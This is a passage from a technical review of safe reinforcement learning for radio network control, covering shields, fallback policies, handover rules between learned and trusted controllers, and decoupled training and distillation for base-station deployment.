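| 7–8 | 0.9 | −0.230 | None | 0.8 |
| 9–10 | 0.8 | −0.241 | Worse | 0.8 |
| 11–12 | 0.8 | −0.241 | None | 0.7 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 39–40 | 0.1 | −0.316 | None | 0 |

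Every drop in reward delays the handover by only two episodes, because the next comparison uses the lower reward as its standard. After 40 episodes, a learner that was always worse than the trusted policy has full control. Random fluctuations would change the timing, but k could still only fall.

The k-shield derives from a robotics method with a stricter condition for lowering k. In *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019) lower k only after the robot reaches a target score. With a target of −0.219, k in the example would fall to 0.9 and stay there.

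The k-shield's random choices also allow a direct comparison of the two policies. Both face similar conditions, so the difference between their average rewards indicates which is currently better. Two episodes in 21 cells contain 840 decisions, and with k at 0.9 the learner makes about 84 of them. The comparison becomes less reliable as the trusted policy acts less often, so an operator might keep k at 0.05 or above, which would leave the trusted policy at least about 42 of the 840 decisions.

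Because k never rises, the k-shield also can't return control to the trusted policy. If a new office block makes the learner's policy unsuitable after k has reached zero, reward falls and the next comparison fails, but k stays at zero. The learner may eventually adapt, but users get poor service until it does. An operator would need a separate rule that raises k again, or a second shield that remains active.

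Zhang and colleagues don't let k rise either, but they add a safeguard that the tilt controller lacks. Their robot executes a weighted average of the two policies' outputs, and the learner adapts to the current weights, so a sudden change in k can disrupt a combination that worked well. They therefore train a second network, the pioneer, to reproduce the current behaviour under the next value of k, and it replaces the learner when k changes. Without the pioneer, performance on a simulated lunar landing dropped sharply once k fell below 0.47. The tilt controller probably needs this safeguard less. It executes either one policy's action or the other's, so lowering k changes how often the learner acts but not the effect of its actions.

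### Results for antenna tilt

The simulated city had 7 base stations with 21 cells and 2,000 users, and antenna tilts could range from 1° to 16°. Feghhi and colleagues ran each experiment with six random seeds and focused on early training, when an unrestricted learner explores most. They present the results as smoothed curves.

Without a shield, the deep Q-network at first performed worse than the rules, as already described. With the state predictor, it performed close to the rules from the start and soon became slightly better. With the k-shield, it followed the rules while the unshielded learner was still worse, then moved towards that learner's higher reward. The actor-critic learner showed the same pattern. Both shields delayed convergence slightly.

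The benefit of using two trusted policies depended on how the shield chose between them. The offline-trained network performed worse than the rules in this simulator. The state predictor could choose the better proposal at each decision, so the weaker policy did little harm. The k-shield chose between the policies with fixed probabilities, and learning was faster when the rules had the higher probability. An operator using the k-shield would therefore have to know in advance which policy to favor.

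Both shields removed most of the early deficit, which supports the basic idea. But the simulation was easier than a real network. Tilt changes had no effect on the capacity score in any experiment, so the controller never faced the full trade-off between coverage and capacity. The simulator also reset every antenna to a random tilt after each episode, so a bad sequence of moves could not last longer than 20 decisions.

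The learner's discount factor of zero was another limitation. Suppose an antenna receives a reward of −0.25 at 4°, −0.28 at 5°, −0.27 at 6° and −0.15 at 7°. A learner with a zero discount factor stays at 4° because the next step is worse. With a factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is −2.50 for staying and −1.74 for moving to 7° and remaining there. The state predictor would block this improvement even if the learner proposed it, because the predictor looks only one move ahead. For the same reason, it can't detect a move that is harmless now but causes problems later.

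### Value estimates for forbidden actions

The tilt learner avoids one problem because its discount factor is zero. With a positive factor, Q-learning adds the discounted value of the highest estimate in the next state to the reward. If that estimate belongs to an action the shield always blocks, no measurement will correct it. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next state has a blocked action with an estimate of 10 and a permitted one with an estimate of 4. The usual target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but the permitted action gives only 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The learner then favours states whose estimated value depends on an action it can't take.

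RLPD-GX, a general method not specific to radio networks, addresses this problem. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, combine old records with new trials and separate the learner from a component they call the guardian. The learner explores freely, and the guardian replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The preprint, *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives the details. The learner stores only executed actions, and its targets use only actions that are permitted in the next state:

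target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over permitted actions a′

Cai and colleagues isolated the effect of this change by comparing RLPD-GX with a learner that had the same guard on its executed actions but used ordinary targets. On three Atari games, the second learner improved at first, but then its value estimates became unstable and its scores collapsed. It still avoided violations about as well as RLPD-GX. A low violation count therefore doesn't show that a shielded learner is still learning anything useful.

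They also prove that the corrected update converges. If two sets of estimates differ by at most D, they differ by at most γD after one update, so repeated updates converge to a single set of values, which are those of the best policy that uses only permitted actions. The proof covers a finite table of states and actions, whereas the experiments used neural networks. It also assumes that every state has at least one permitted action.

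Safety depends on a predefined rule for which actions are permitted in each state, and the proof doesn't establish that this rule is correct. In a test on the game Seaquest, violations became rarer but still occurred. The median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative.

Across 26 games with 100,000 steps each, RLPD-GX averaged 3.02 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The method it extends scored 2.07, and the strongest competitor scored 2.69. Games suit such a guard because their rules are fixed. A network operator has no complete list of harmful tilt changes and would have to get one from a predictor or a model of the network, as temporal-logic shields do.

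### Correcting a slice allocation

*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) uses a latency predictor to determine which actions are permitted in network slicing. Every 100 milliseconds, its controller observes each slice's share of recent traffic and divides a base station's bandwidth among the video, voice and virtual-reality gaming slices. It has no trusted policy. Nagib et al. considered switching to rules when the predicted SLA cost is too high, as OnSlicing does, but judged those rules too slow because they search a grid of settings.

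SafeSlice handles average latency through the reward. Half the weight goes to saving bandwidth and half to a score for each slice:

score = 1 / [1 + exp(c₁(latency − c₂))]

Here c₂ is the latency limit and c₁ sets how steeply the score falls near it. With a limit of 10 milliseconds and c₁ at 1, the score is 0.99 at 5 milliseconds, 0.73 at 9, 0.50 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. The learner therefore loses reward before latency reaches the limit.

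A safety layer checks each decision by predicting every slice's latency under the proposed allocation. If any prediction exceeds its limit, the layer searches for allocations that meet all the limits and executes the one closest to the proposal. The learner continues to update after deployment.

The simulations combined recorded gaming traffic with artificial video and voice traffic. After training, each learner ran for 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes of network time. Some tests changed the traffic, some cut the gaming latency limit from 10 to 5 milliseconds, and some did both. Compared with two other learners, one unconstrained and one using a Lagrangian method, SafeSlice reduced average latency by up to 83.23%, violations by up to 93.24% and resource use by up to 22.13%. Each figure is the largest difference from either learner. The resource saving must be relative to the Lagrangian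 method, because the unconstrained learner used fewer resources than SafeSlice. The Lagrangian method controlled violations well only under conditions like those in training.

The protection depends on a predictor whose typical error was 4.42 milliseconds, almost as large as the stricter limit of 5 milliseconds. The layer also picks the closest acceptable allocation, which will often only just meet the limit. If errors followed a normal distribution with that spread, an allocation predicted at exactly 10 milliseconds would exceed the 10-millisecond limit half the time. To keep that risk at 5%, the layer would have to accept only allocations predicted below 2.7 milliseconds, and for the 5-millisecond limit no prediction would be low enough.

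That calculation may be too pessimistic, because the error figure covers latencies from 0 to 50 milliseconds and errors near the limit could be smaller. Nagib and colleagues say a perfect predictor gave very similar results, but they omit the figures. They do find that SafeSlice performs relatively worse under the stricter limit, and suggest prediction error as a cause.

If heavy overload leaves no allocation with acceptable predicted latency, the published algorithm also has no action to select. A trusted policy would at least provide one, such as giving priority to voice calls.

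*FAROS* (2026), another slicing controller, uses an arbiter to check the learner's proposals, and the arbiter changed 22.61% of them. In risky states, 16.79% of the proposals were on a list of prohibited actions, but none of the executed actions were. The filter guarantees this whether or not the list is complete. The controller earned an average reward of 0.278, compared with 0.246 for a simpler shielded version. A fixed rule matched to the test model earned 0.302, so the learner still did worse than a policy that needed no exploration.

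### Energy saving without a fallback

A designer can also build the limits into training and deploy the finished policy without a shield. Kumar (2026), in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO*, does this for a controller that puts cells to sleep to save energy. Every second, the controller sets each of seven simulated cells to active, light sleep or deep sleep. Light sleep uses 60% of the energy of active mode and leaves 70% of the capacity, while deep sleep uses 30% of the energy and leaves 35% of the capacity.

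The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change the policy. Kumar adds Lagrange multipliers for SLA violations, delay and throughput, and a penalty for each mode change. Training alternates between normal traffic, with 10 to 25 users per cell, and stress traffic, with 35 to 60. A third type, with different bursts or hotspots, appears only in the tests.

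The following figures are averages over five random seeds. Each entry gives the energy saved relative to keeping every cell active, followed by the SLA violation rate.

| Controller | Normal traffic | Stress traffic | Unseen stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load threshold | 57.0%; 0% | 9.7%; 0% | 26.4%; 0% |
| Separate thresholds for sleeping and waking | 58.6%; 0.08% | 0%; 0% | 20.7%; 0% |
| PPO without constraints | 66.1%; 83.76% | 15.6%; 99.92% | 22.0%; 97.72% |
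| Constrained PPO, normal training only | 56.7%; 0.04% | 8.1%; 47.44% | 18.7%; 43.56% |
| Constrained PPO, mixed training | 41.4%; 0.72% | 10.5%; 0% | 22.9%; 0% |

Without the constraints, PPO violated the SLA almost constantly under stress. The policy trained only on normal traffic had a violation rate of 0.04% under normal traffic but over 40% in both stress tests, a failure that testing on normal traffic alone would not have revealed. Mixed training removed the violations under stress but reduced the energy saved under normal traffic from 56.7% to 41.4%.

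Kumar trained the policies and froze them before testing, so these rates don't show what users would experience while the controller learned on a live network. Its 200,000 training decisions would take about 56 hours there. A frozen policy also can't adapt to traffic unlike anything in its training, and without a fallback, nothing replaces it when it fails.

The simple load threshold had no violations in any test. It saved considerably more energy than the mixed-training policy under normal traffic and somewhat more under unseen stress. The mixed-training policy saved more under the stress traffic it had trained on, but by less than one percentage point. It also changed modes less often than the simple threshold, though under normal traffic the version with separate thresholds changed modes even less often. An operator that already used the load threshold as its trusted policy would gain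 little from handing over to this learner, even if the handover were perfectly safe.

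## Testbed experiments: when exploration is paused and when it resumes

Liu and colleagues built OnSlicing on a laboratory network. Unlike Kumar's controller, it keeps learning while it serves users. When a slice is about to use up its allowance of poor service, a trusted policy takes over for the rest of the day.

Each slice has its own learner, which sets ten quantities every 15 minutes. Six concern the radio link: bandwidth, scheduling method and how cautiously to choose the MCS, each for uplink and downlink. The other four are transport bandwidth, transport path, processor share and memory. The reward is the negative of the resources used, so the learner looks for the smallest allocation that works. A Lagrange multiplier penalises poor service, but it adjusts only after users have experienced the poor service, so OnSlicing adds two more protections.

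### Preparation before launch

The first protection is imitation. Liu and colleagues record how the trusted policy runs the network and train each learner to copy its actions, a method called behaviour cloning. Training minimises the average squared difference between the two policies' actions,

(1/N) Σ |π_b(s_n) − π(s_n)|²

over N recorded states s_n, so the learner starts roughly level with the trusted policy.

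The second protection, the switch, uses another neural network trained on the same records. This network estimates the trusted policy's remaining cost, which is the sum of the fractions by which the slice would miss its target from now until the end of the day with the trusted policy in control. It outputs both a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, because the mean can be low even when the spread is wide, and relying on the mean alone could make the switch happen too late.

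### When the trusted policy takes over

In each slot, OnSlicing adds a cautious estimate of the remaining cost to the cost so far. The trusted policy takes over if

cost so far + μ + ησ ≥ T·C_max

Here T is the number of slots in a day, C_max is the average cost the SLA permits, and η sets the degree of caution. With 96 slots and a C_max of 0.05, the day's budget is 4.8.

Suppose the cost so far is 3.9, μ is 0.4, σ is 0.2 and η is 2. The total is 3.9 + 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.7, so the learner continues. The next slot adds 0.15 to the cost while μ and σ stay the same, so the total rises to 4.85 and the trusted policy takes over. With η at 3, the first total would have been 4.9, and the trusted policy would have taken over one slot earlier. With η at 0, the learner could have continued until the cost so far reached 4.4.

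The rule resembles the exploration budget in conservative bandits, but it resets the budget each day and reserves part of it for the trusted policy's own cost. It has no proof comparable to the one for conservative bandits. If the remaining cost follows a normal distribution with the estimated mean and spread, switching exactly at the threshold with η = 2 still leaves a 2.3% chance of a violation that day. The sum also leaves out the cost of the learner's next slot, which can reach 1. In the example, a complete outage in that slot would raise the cost from 3.9 to 4.9 and exceed the day's limit before the trusted policy could act.

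After a switch, the trusted policy stays in control until the day ends, and the learner starts the next day with a full budget. This prevents rapid switching back and forth, but a false alarm at 8 a.m. stops the learner from exploring for 16 hours.

### Learning from a day that was cut short

OnSlicing trains its learners with PPO, an on-policy method that evaluates each action by the rewards that followed it, assuming that the same policy made the later decisions. This assumption fails when the trusted policy runs some of the slots. Liu and colleagues found that including those slots made training diverge, so they discard them.

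Discarding the slots controlled by the trusted policy creates a new problem. Every reward is negative, so a day with fewer slots has a higher total reward. Suppose a learner uses 20% of the resources in each slot and loses control after 60 slots, and the trusted policy uses 52% in each of the remaining 36. The day's total reward depends on how the update treats those 36 slots.

| Treatment of the last 36 slots | Total reward |
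|---|---|
| Left out | −12.0 |
| Counted at the trusted policy's resource use | −30.7 |
| Counted at the learner's expected resource use | −19.2 |

A full day under the learner would also earn −19.2. If the update left out the slots after the switch, losing control would appear to save resources. If it counted the trusted policy's resource use, the learner's first 60 decisions would be penalized for allocations that another policy made. OnSlicing instead adds, at the point of the switch, an estimate of the reward that the learner would have earned by staying in control until the end of the day.

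The learner in this example still loses 36 of 96 slots of training data. The budget resets at the start of each day and runs down, so switches tend to come late, and the learner collects the least data on evening traffic. An operator could start the budget period at a different hour each day to spread the loss more evenly.

### Results on the testbed

The testbed had one 4G and one 5G base station, both running open-source software, and three smartphones in a metal enclosure that blocked interference. Each phone served one slice. The augmented-reality slice needed an average response time within 500 milliseconds, the video slice needed 30 frames per second, and the remote-control slice needed 99.999% reliable radio transmission. Liu and colleagues scaled down traffic patterns from Telecom Italia's records for the province of Trento to what the equipment could carry. Each phone imitated many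 users by sending overlapping requests.

The trusted policy came from a search over a grid of settings. For each traffic level, it used the smallest allocation on the grid that met the slice's target. The first table shows averages over the whole learning phase for OnSlicing and three altered versions.

| Version, during learning | Resource use | SLA violations |
|---|---|---|
| OnSlicing | 29.07% | 0.06% |
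| Switch only after the limit is exceeded | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| No switch | 29.64% | 2.94% |
| Large random errors added to the cost estimate | 52.91% | 1.03% |

The switch reduced violations, and most of the reduction did not depend on prediction. A rule that switched only after the limit was broken cut the violation rate from 2.94% to 0.33%, and adding the cost estimate lowered it to 0.06%. The version without a switch still did far better than the learner with a fixed penalty, whose violation rate exceeded 30% at times, so imitation and the adjustable penalty probably prevented more violations than the switch did.

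The version with random errors in its estimate had three times as many violations as the one that made no prediction, and it used as much of the network as the trusted policy. False alarms probably caused the high resource use. If the correct total is 2 below the budget all day, errors with a standard deviation of 1 have a 2.3% chance of triggering the switch in any one slot and an 89% chance of triggering it at least once in 96 slots. Errors in the other direction delay necessary switches.

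The second table compares the controllers after learning.

| Controller, after learning | Resource use | SLA violations |
|---|---|---|
| OnSlicing | 20.19% | 0.00% |
| Adapted OnRL | 23.08% | 15.40% |
| Trusted policy | 52.18% | 0.00% |
| Approximate formulas | 59.04% | 3.13% |

OnSlicing used 61% fewer resources than the trusted policy and had no violations. Even during learning, it used 44% fewer. Part of this gain may come from waste in the trusted policy, whose coarse grid rounds each allocation up to the next available setting.

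We can learn little about switching rules from the comparison with OnRL, a live-learning system for video calls. Liu and colleagues had to add a penalty for poor service before OnRL could manage slices. It had the same rule-based backup as OnSlicing, but it learned from scratch and lacked OnSlicing's method for resolving competing requests. When OnSlicing itself did without that method and simply scaled every request down in proportion whenever slices together requested more than the network had, its violation rate after learning rose from zero to 3.66%.

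### From the laboratory to an operating network

Liu and colleagues count a violation when a slice's accumulated cost exceeds its limit, but they don't say what the 0.06% is a share of. An epoch of 1,000 slots contains about ten days for each of three slices, so if the figure were a share of days, one violated day would be about 3%. The highest spike during learning was only 1%, which suggests that the figure is a share of slots. If each violated day was over its limit for only the last four slots, 0.06% of slots would be 1.4% of days. An operator that owes a customer compensation for each violated day would care about the share of days.

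OnSlicing's zero violations after learning also depended on spare capacity. In another test, with a fixed MCS, it had no violations on 5G but an average violation rate of 0.66% on 4G, where the radio link could not carry peak traffic. Switching to the trusted policy can't help there, because that policy uses the same radio link.

The phones stayed in one place and had no neighbouring cells to interfere with them. The replayed traffic was also unrealistic because it didn't respond to bad service. Real users might abandon a stuttering video, which lowers the load, or keep reloading it, which raises the load just when the trusted policy takes over.

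Time is the larger obstacle. The learners usually converged within 100 epochs, or 100,000 slots. That took at most about six days at the testbed's accelerated pace, but it would take almost three years at 15 minutes per slot. Liu and colleagues suggest that slices could shorten the training time by sharing what they learn.

The same researchers judged OnSlicing's approach unsuitable for settings that change hourly or less often. In *Atlas*, Liu and colleagues instead find a good configuration in a corrected simulator, then use live trials only to learn how the real network differs from the simulator. This took 100 live trials, or about four days at one an hour. The first live configuration scored 0.65 for service quality on a scale from 0 to 1, below the required 0.9, although it had scored 0.905 in the simulator. A learner that had copied a trusted policy would probably have avoided this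 poor start.

### Switching on an unsafe state

OnSlicing's rule suits an SLA that tolerates some poor service over a day. A daily budget is too slow when a backlog can grow out of control within seconds. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) proposes a trigger based on the current state and compares it to training wheels on a bicycle.

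The learner distributes requests among ten simulated servers and decides how long to wait before sending a duplicate of a slow request to another server. Duplicates help when the load is light but can overwhelm the servers when it is heavy. If any server's queue reaches 100 requests, a simple rule replaces the learner and sends each new request to the shortest queue, without duplicates. The rule applies until every queue is empty.

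The learner needs a penalty for triggering this fallback. At first its own choices are almost random, so the simple rule serves users better than it does. Without a penalty, the learner would discover that the quickest way to a good reward is to overload a server and let the rule take over. Mao and colleagues therefore minimise

total response time + β × time under the fallback

with β set to 500. Response time accumulates once for every unfinished request, so a second under the fallback counts as much as 500 requests waiting for a second. OnSlicing's designers faced a similar false incentive when they valued the shortened day, but they removed it without a separate charge for switching.

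The penalty is supported by a theorem which shows that if the best policy for the original problem never enters an unsafe state, it is also the best policy when unsafe states carry an infinite penalty. The threshold therefore has to be high enough to allow good policies. If the best policy sometimes lets a queue reach 110, a threshold of 100 will rule it out. The theorem doesn't describe the experiment exactly, because the experiment used a finite penalty and a fallback policy that recovers from unsafe states.

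Mao and colleagues changed the workload suddenly three times. After each change, the learner's policy no longer suited the workload and queues passed 100, but the fallback kept them below 300 and response times below 100 milliseconds. Without the fallback, a learner's queues soon grew without limit. The protected learner eventually cut response times by about 10% compared with the best fixed rule for each of two workloads. Unlike the k-shield, the fallback remained available after the learner had gained control, so it could take over when the workload changed.

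If the policy had been stable for a long time and then triggered the fallback several times in quick succession, the controller also explored more by making its choices more random, then slowly reduced the randomness. Frequent fallbacks were a sign that conditions had changed and the old policy was out of date. On a radio network, a broken antenna could also cause frequent fallbacks, and more exploration would then make the problem worse.

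### Switching on unfamiliar inputs or disagreement

A queue or a cost total reveals trouble only once it has begun. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for earlier signs that a learned policy is out of its depth. Their example was video streaming, in which a player chooses the picture quality of each few seconds of video. The learned policy was a system called Pensieve, and the trusted policy was a simple rule based on how much video the player had already downloaded. They compared three signals:

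- **Unfamiliar inputs:** A detector trained on past network speeds reports whether recent speeds look different.
- **Disagreement about actions:** Five policies, trained in the same way from different random starting points, propose different actions.
- **Disagreement about value:** Five networks give different estimates of the reward that Pensieve will earn.

Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network speeds, two measured on mobile networks and four artificial. They adjusted the thresholds so that all three signals did equally well when training and test conditions matched. Under matched conditions, Pensieve with any of the signals did better than the simple rule but worse than Pensieve alone, because some switches were unnecessary. On the 30 mismatched pairs of training and test sets, Pensieve alone usually did worse than the simple rule, and sometimes worse than random choices.

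All three signals improved Pensieve's average and worst results on the mismatched pairs, but disagreement about actions was by far the weakest, with an average still worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five policies had learned different but equally good ways to act, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions and the threshold had to be set too high. The signal based on unfamiliar inputs gave the best results both on average and in the worst case, while disagreement about value gave higher gains in the best case.

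The experiments required several alarms in a row before switching, three in the case of the input detector, to avoid reacting to a single odd reading. In an invented example where each of 96 daily readings has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a rule that reacts to one alarm will switch needlessly on 99% of days, while a rule that waits for three in a row will do so on about 1%. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so the benefit would be smaller. When the alarm is genuine, waiting for two more readings adds half an hour of poor service with 15-minute slots.

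Pensieve had finished learning before these tests, but a live learner reaches unfamiliar states by design when it explores. A detector trained only on data from before launch would keep interrupting it, and the learner might never get enough experience to make those states familiar. Retraining the detector on new data removes this conflict but weakens the protection, because the states of a slowly deteriorating network become familiar too. Unfamiliarity is therefore better used as one input to the decision to pause exploration than as the only one. OnSlicing uses it this way when σ grows in states that were rare in the estimator's training data.

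The check for unfamiliar inputs took 0.5 milliseconds, the one for disagreement about actions took 3, and the one for disagreement about value took 4. These delays are negligible for video or slicing, but *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that some RAN control loops last only about 10 milliseconds, with just a fraction of that available for safety checks. A 4-millisecond check would use about 40% of such a loop, and link adaptation would already be on another slot when the result arrived.

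### Returning control to the learner

The simplest rule for resuming exploration returns control to the learner as soon as the state is safe again. *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2024) uses this rule for networks in which packets wait in queues. The learner acts inside a limited set of queue lengths, and a trusted policy acts everywhere else.

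They designed this to break what they call an extrapolation loop, in which a neural network makes bad choices in unfamiliar states, those choices lengthen the queues, and the longer queues are even less familiar. They prove that average queue lengths stay finite whatever the learner does, as long as the learning region is finite and the trusted policy can itself keep the queues stable. A finite average queue may still cause far too much delay for a phone call.

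Returning control to the learner as soon as the queue falls below the threshold can cause rapid switching. Suppose the threshold is 100 packets, a poor learner adds 10 packets to the queue per step, and the trusted policy removes 10. Control then switches at every step. If the trusted policy empties the queue first, as in Mao and colleagues' design, control switches every ten steps. The learner is in control half the time under either rule, but emptying the queue gives it experience of short queues as well as long ones. Less frequent switching also suits equipment that takes time to reconfigure.

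*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the learner only when another switch to the fallback looks unlikely. The controller simulates the learner for a number of steps and checks that it would not trigger the fallback. A simpler version requires the state to be a certain distance from the switching boundary. The results hardly depended on the exact number of steps or distance.

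| Design | Trusted policy takes over when | Learner resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (OnSlicing) | The day's projected cost reaches the budget | The next day begins |
| Mao and colleagues | Any queue reaches 100 | All queues are empty |
| Wigmore and colleagues | Queues leave the learning region | Queues re-enter it |
| Phan and colleagues | The next action could make recovery impossible | A simulation predicts no early switch, or the state is far from the boundary |

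Resuming exploration makes little sense if the learner then repeats its mistake. Mao and colleagues discard data from the fallback, as OnSlicing does, and note that this can waste a large share of the experience just after a workload change, when the learner needs it most. Wigmore and colleagues also leave the fallback's actions out of the update, but they include their consequences in the estimated value of the learner's earlier action. If that action leads to 20 steps of long queues under the fallback, its estimated value falls.

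Phan and colleagues go further and keep training the learner during the pause. The learner proposes actions without executing them, and a one-step simulation supplies the results. Any proposal that would trigger the fallback gets a large penalty. They compared this penalty with training on the fallback's replacement actions in a test on balancing a simulated pendulum. From 1,000 random starting positions, learners trained on the replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while learners trained with the penalty never did. The replacement data, like the data from the tilt learner behind its shield, contained no evidence that the learner's own proposals were bad. On a radio network, the penalty method would need a model that can predict the results of actions that were never executed.

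*SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) describes a controller that undoes individual changes instead of pausing the learner. It ranks possible settings with a prediction model and chooses among them with help from a language model, rather than using reinforcement learning. After each change it waits 10 seconds, compares the KPIs with those from before, and restores the old setting if the struggling user has not improved or the other slice's performance has worsened. If live measurements contradict its learned rules in at least three of the last ten checks, it explores again and rebuilds the rules.

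Al-Chaab and colleagues tested the method over the air with two commercial 5G devices, but their violation rates come from a simulated cell with 26 users. In that simulation, the check after each change reduced latency violations from 8.9% to 5.2% in the broadband slice and from 11.2% to 6.8% in the low-latency slice. A bad change affects users for at least 10 seconds, and a comparison that short can mislead because a harmful setting may look like an improvement if traffic happens to fall during the wait.

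### When the trusted policy inherits a bad state

Every fallback depends on the trusted policy being able to recover from the state in which it takes over. Phan and colleagues call the set of such states the recoverable region. Their example is a rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as possible. At speed v with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 4 metres at 4 metres per second and 2 metres per second squared. It stops in time if the fallback takes over 5 metres from a wall, but at 3 metres it hits the wall even though the fallback works perfectly.

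A backlog has the same effect in a network. Suppose a learner leaves 300 requests waiting and the servers can handle 100 a second. If 90 new requests arrive each second, the fallback policy clears the backlog in 30 seconds. At 99 a second it takes five minutes, and at 100 the backlog never clears. The same policy would have had no backlog had it been in control from the start, so its good record doesn't prove that it can clear one left by a learner.

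This may help explain a late switch on the OnSlicing testbed. In the twelfth slot of one day, the video slice suddenly performed badly. The trusted policy took over and resource use rose from about 20% to 35%, but the slice still slightly exceeded its limit. Liu and colleagues attribute such delays to states that the cost estimator had not seen. Its first training records came from periods when the trusted policy was in control, so they contained few of the states that a learner can leave the slice in. In those states μ is probably too low, and σ may not be large enough to make up for it.

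The estimator improves as real handovers to the trusted policy provide the missing examples, including the slots that the learner's update discards. But the first of these handovers affect live users. An operator could collect some examples in a laboratory beforehand by letting a poor policy run a slice for a while, handing over to the trusted policy at different times of day, and recording how long recovery takes and how much service degrades in the meantime.

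## Prototype systems: separating policy updates from live decisions and evaluation

A controller that keeps learning in a live network has to update its policy while it serves users. Computing an update can delay a decision due within a millisecond. If updates are frequent, no version runs long enough for the operator to tell whether it is better than the one before. Decoupled updates can solve both problems if training runs outside the decision loop and each version stays fixed while the operator measures its performance.

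### Training outside the decision loop

On the link-adaptation prototype of You et al., choosing a modulation and coding scheme takes about 0.5 milliseconds and one round of training takes about 6 milliseconds. A conventional deep Q-network does these steps in sequence. If it trained after every decision, it would make a new choice only once every six or seven 1-millisecond slots, and the base station would have to reuse an old one in between. In simulations of such delays by You et al., an existing learned controller's throughput fell as the delay grew.

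Their design, Decoupling-DQN, splits the controller into two modules. The inference module sits inside the base station's software and makes the live decisions. The training module is a separate program that can run on another machine. They work together in a cycle:

1. In each slot, the inference module picks the scheme with the highest estimated value.
2. When the result arrives, the controller stores the state, the scheme, the reward and the next state in a pool of 4,096 records.
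3. Every 50 slots, the training module draws 64 records from the pool and adjusts its own neural network.
4. Every 500 slots, or half a second, it sends a copy of its weights, the numbers that define the network, to the inference module.

Loading new weights also takes time, so the inference module holds two networks. One makes decisions while the other receives the weights, and they swap roles once the current decision is finished. If no decision arrives within 0.5 milliseconds, the base station reuses the previous scheme. About 90% of decisions met this deadline, so up to one in ten may have been a repeat. The timeout protects users only from late decisions. The design has no trusted policy and does not check new weights before they take effect.

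Delayed feedback also complicates learning. In the prototype by You and colleagues, a scheme chosen in slot 100 applies to a transmission in slot 104, and the phone's feedback arrives in slot 112. By then the controller has made a dozen newer decisions. If it attributed the feedback to its latest choice, it would credit or penalize the wrong scheme whenever the scheme had changed in the meantime. The prototype therefore holds each record open until the matching feedback arrives. It also divides the reward for a delivered block by the number of attempts, so the learner can't increase its reward by choosing schemes that are too dense and relying on retransmission.

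### Results of the link-adaptation prototype

The testbed consisted of one 4G base station and one receiver in a laboratory, both built from software-defined radios. While someone carried the receiver around the room, Decoupling-DQN delivered about 70% more data than the usual rule and 40% more than a Bayesian method. Its block error rate was 14%, compared with 10% for the rule and 23% for the Bayesian method. When the receiver stood still, Decoupling-DQN did only slightly better than either. In a run where the receiver moved and then stopped, it delivered about 35% more data overall than the rule and 15% more than the Bayesian method.

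The 70% figure probably overstates the advantage, because the researchers chose the rule's step size in the stationary test and kept it for the moving one. They picked the smallest of three values, which suits a stable channel. If the steps are in decibels, the rule needs 1,000 successes in a row, which take at least a second, to raise its correction by one decibel. A larger step might have followed the moving receiver better. The testbed experiments also didn't include a version of the same learner that combined training and inference, so they don't show how much of the gain came from separating them.

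In simulations on the recorded channel, Decoupling-DQN lost 6.9% of its throughput when feedback arrived 8 milliseconds late, while the rule lost about 30%. Training every 10, 20 or 50 milliseconds gave similar results, but performance dropped significantly at 100 milliseconds. The learner took about 12 seconds to converge, so a phone that connects for only a few seconds would gain little unless the controller started from weights learned on other phones.

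You and colleagues also analyse the lag between the two modules. They define it as the largest difference between the action values in the deployed network and those in the training network, and give the bound

lag ≤ L · U · α

where U is the number of steps between copies, α is the learning rate and L measures how strongly the values respond to changes in the weights. More frequent copying or slower learning reduces the lag. They conclude that the extra error is negligible if the lag is small. But the theorem they build on multiplies any error in a single update by at least 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 180 with their discount factor of 0.9. An extra error of 0.01 could add 1.8 to the bound. Since L is unknown for a real neural network, the analysis shows what reduces the lag but not how short the interval has to be.

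### One learner for many base stations

Separate training also lets many controllers share one learner. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* describes such a system, which Ericsson researchers built for link adaptation. A single learner trains the policy, while 40 actors run copies of it in 14 simulations at a time. The actors send their records to a shared memory that holds up to 16 million, and the learner broadcasts new weights about every five seconds.

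The resulting policy achieved about 10% higher cell throughput than the usual rule when phones always had data waiting, and about 20% higher throughput at high speeds. It trained on roughly 3 billion samples from 240,000 simulated scenarios. One live cell making 1,000 decisions a second would take 35 days to produce that many samples, but a thousand cells would take less than an hour.

The paper explains how the same arrangement could work in an operating network, with actors in the base stations and the learner in a data centre. The exploration settings would have to change, however. Each simulated actor chose actions at random at a fixed rate throughout training. The rates averaged 5.5%, but the highest was 40%, which no operator would want in a live cell. Because the actors in the simulated system share one policy, a harmful set of weights would also reach all of them with the next broadcast.

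### Policies small enough for a base station

The prototype's half-millisecond decision ran on a laptop and served one receiver. The baseband hardware that processes signals in a base station is much more restrictive. According to *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks*, also from Ericsson, deployable models must produce an output within 100 microseconds and often have only a few tens of kilobytes of memory. The base station also has to repeat the calculation for every phone it schedules.

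The paper's solution is policy distillation, in which a small student network learns to copy a large teacher. The teacher has about 105,000 parameters, which would take up 420 kilobytes at four bytes each, and the smallest student has 3,500, or 14 kilobytes. The method first converts the teacher's action values into probabilities:

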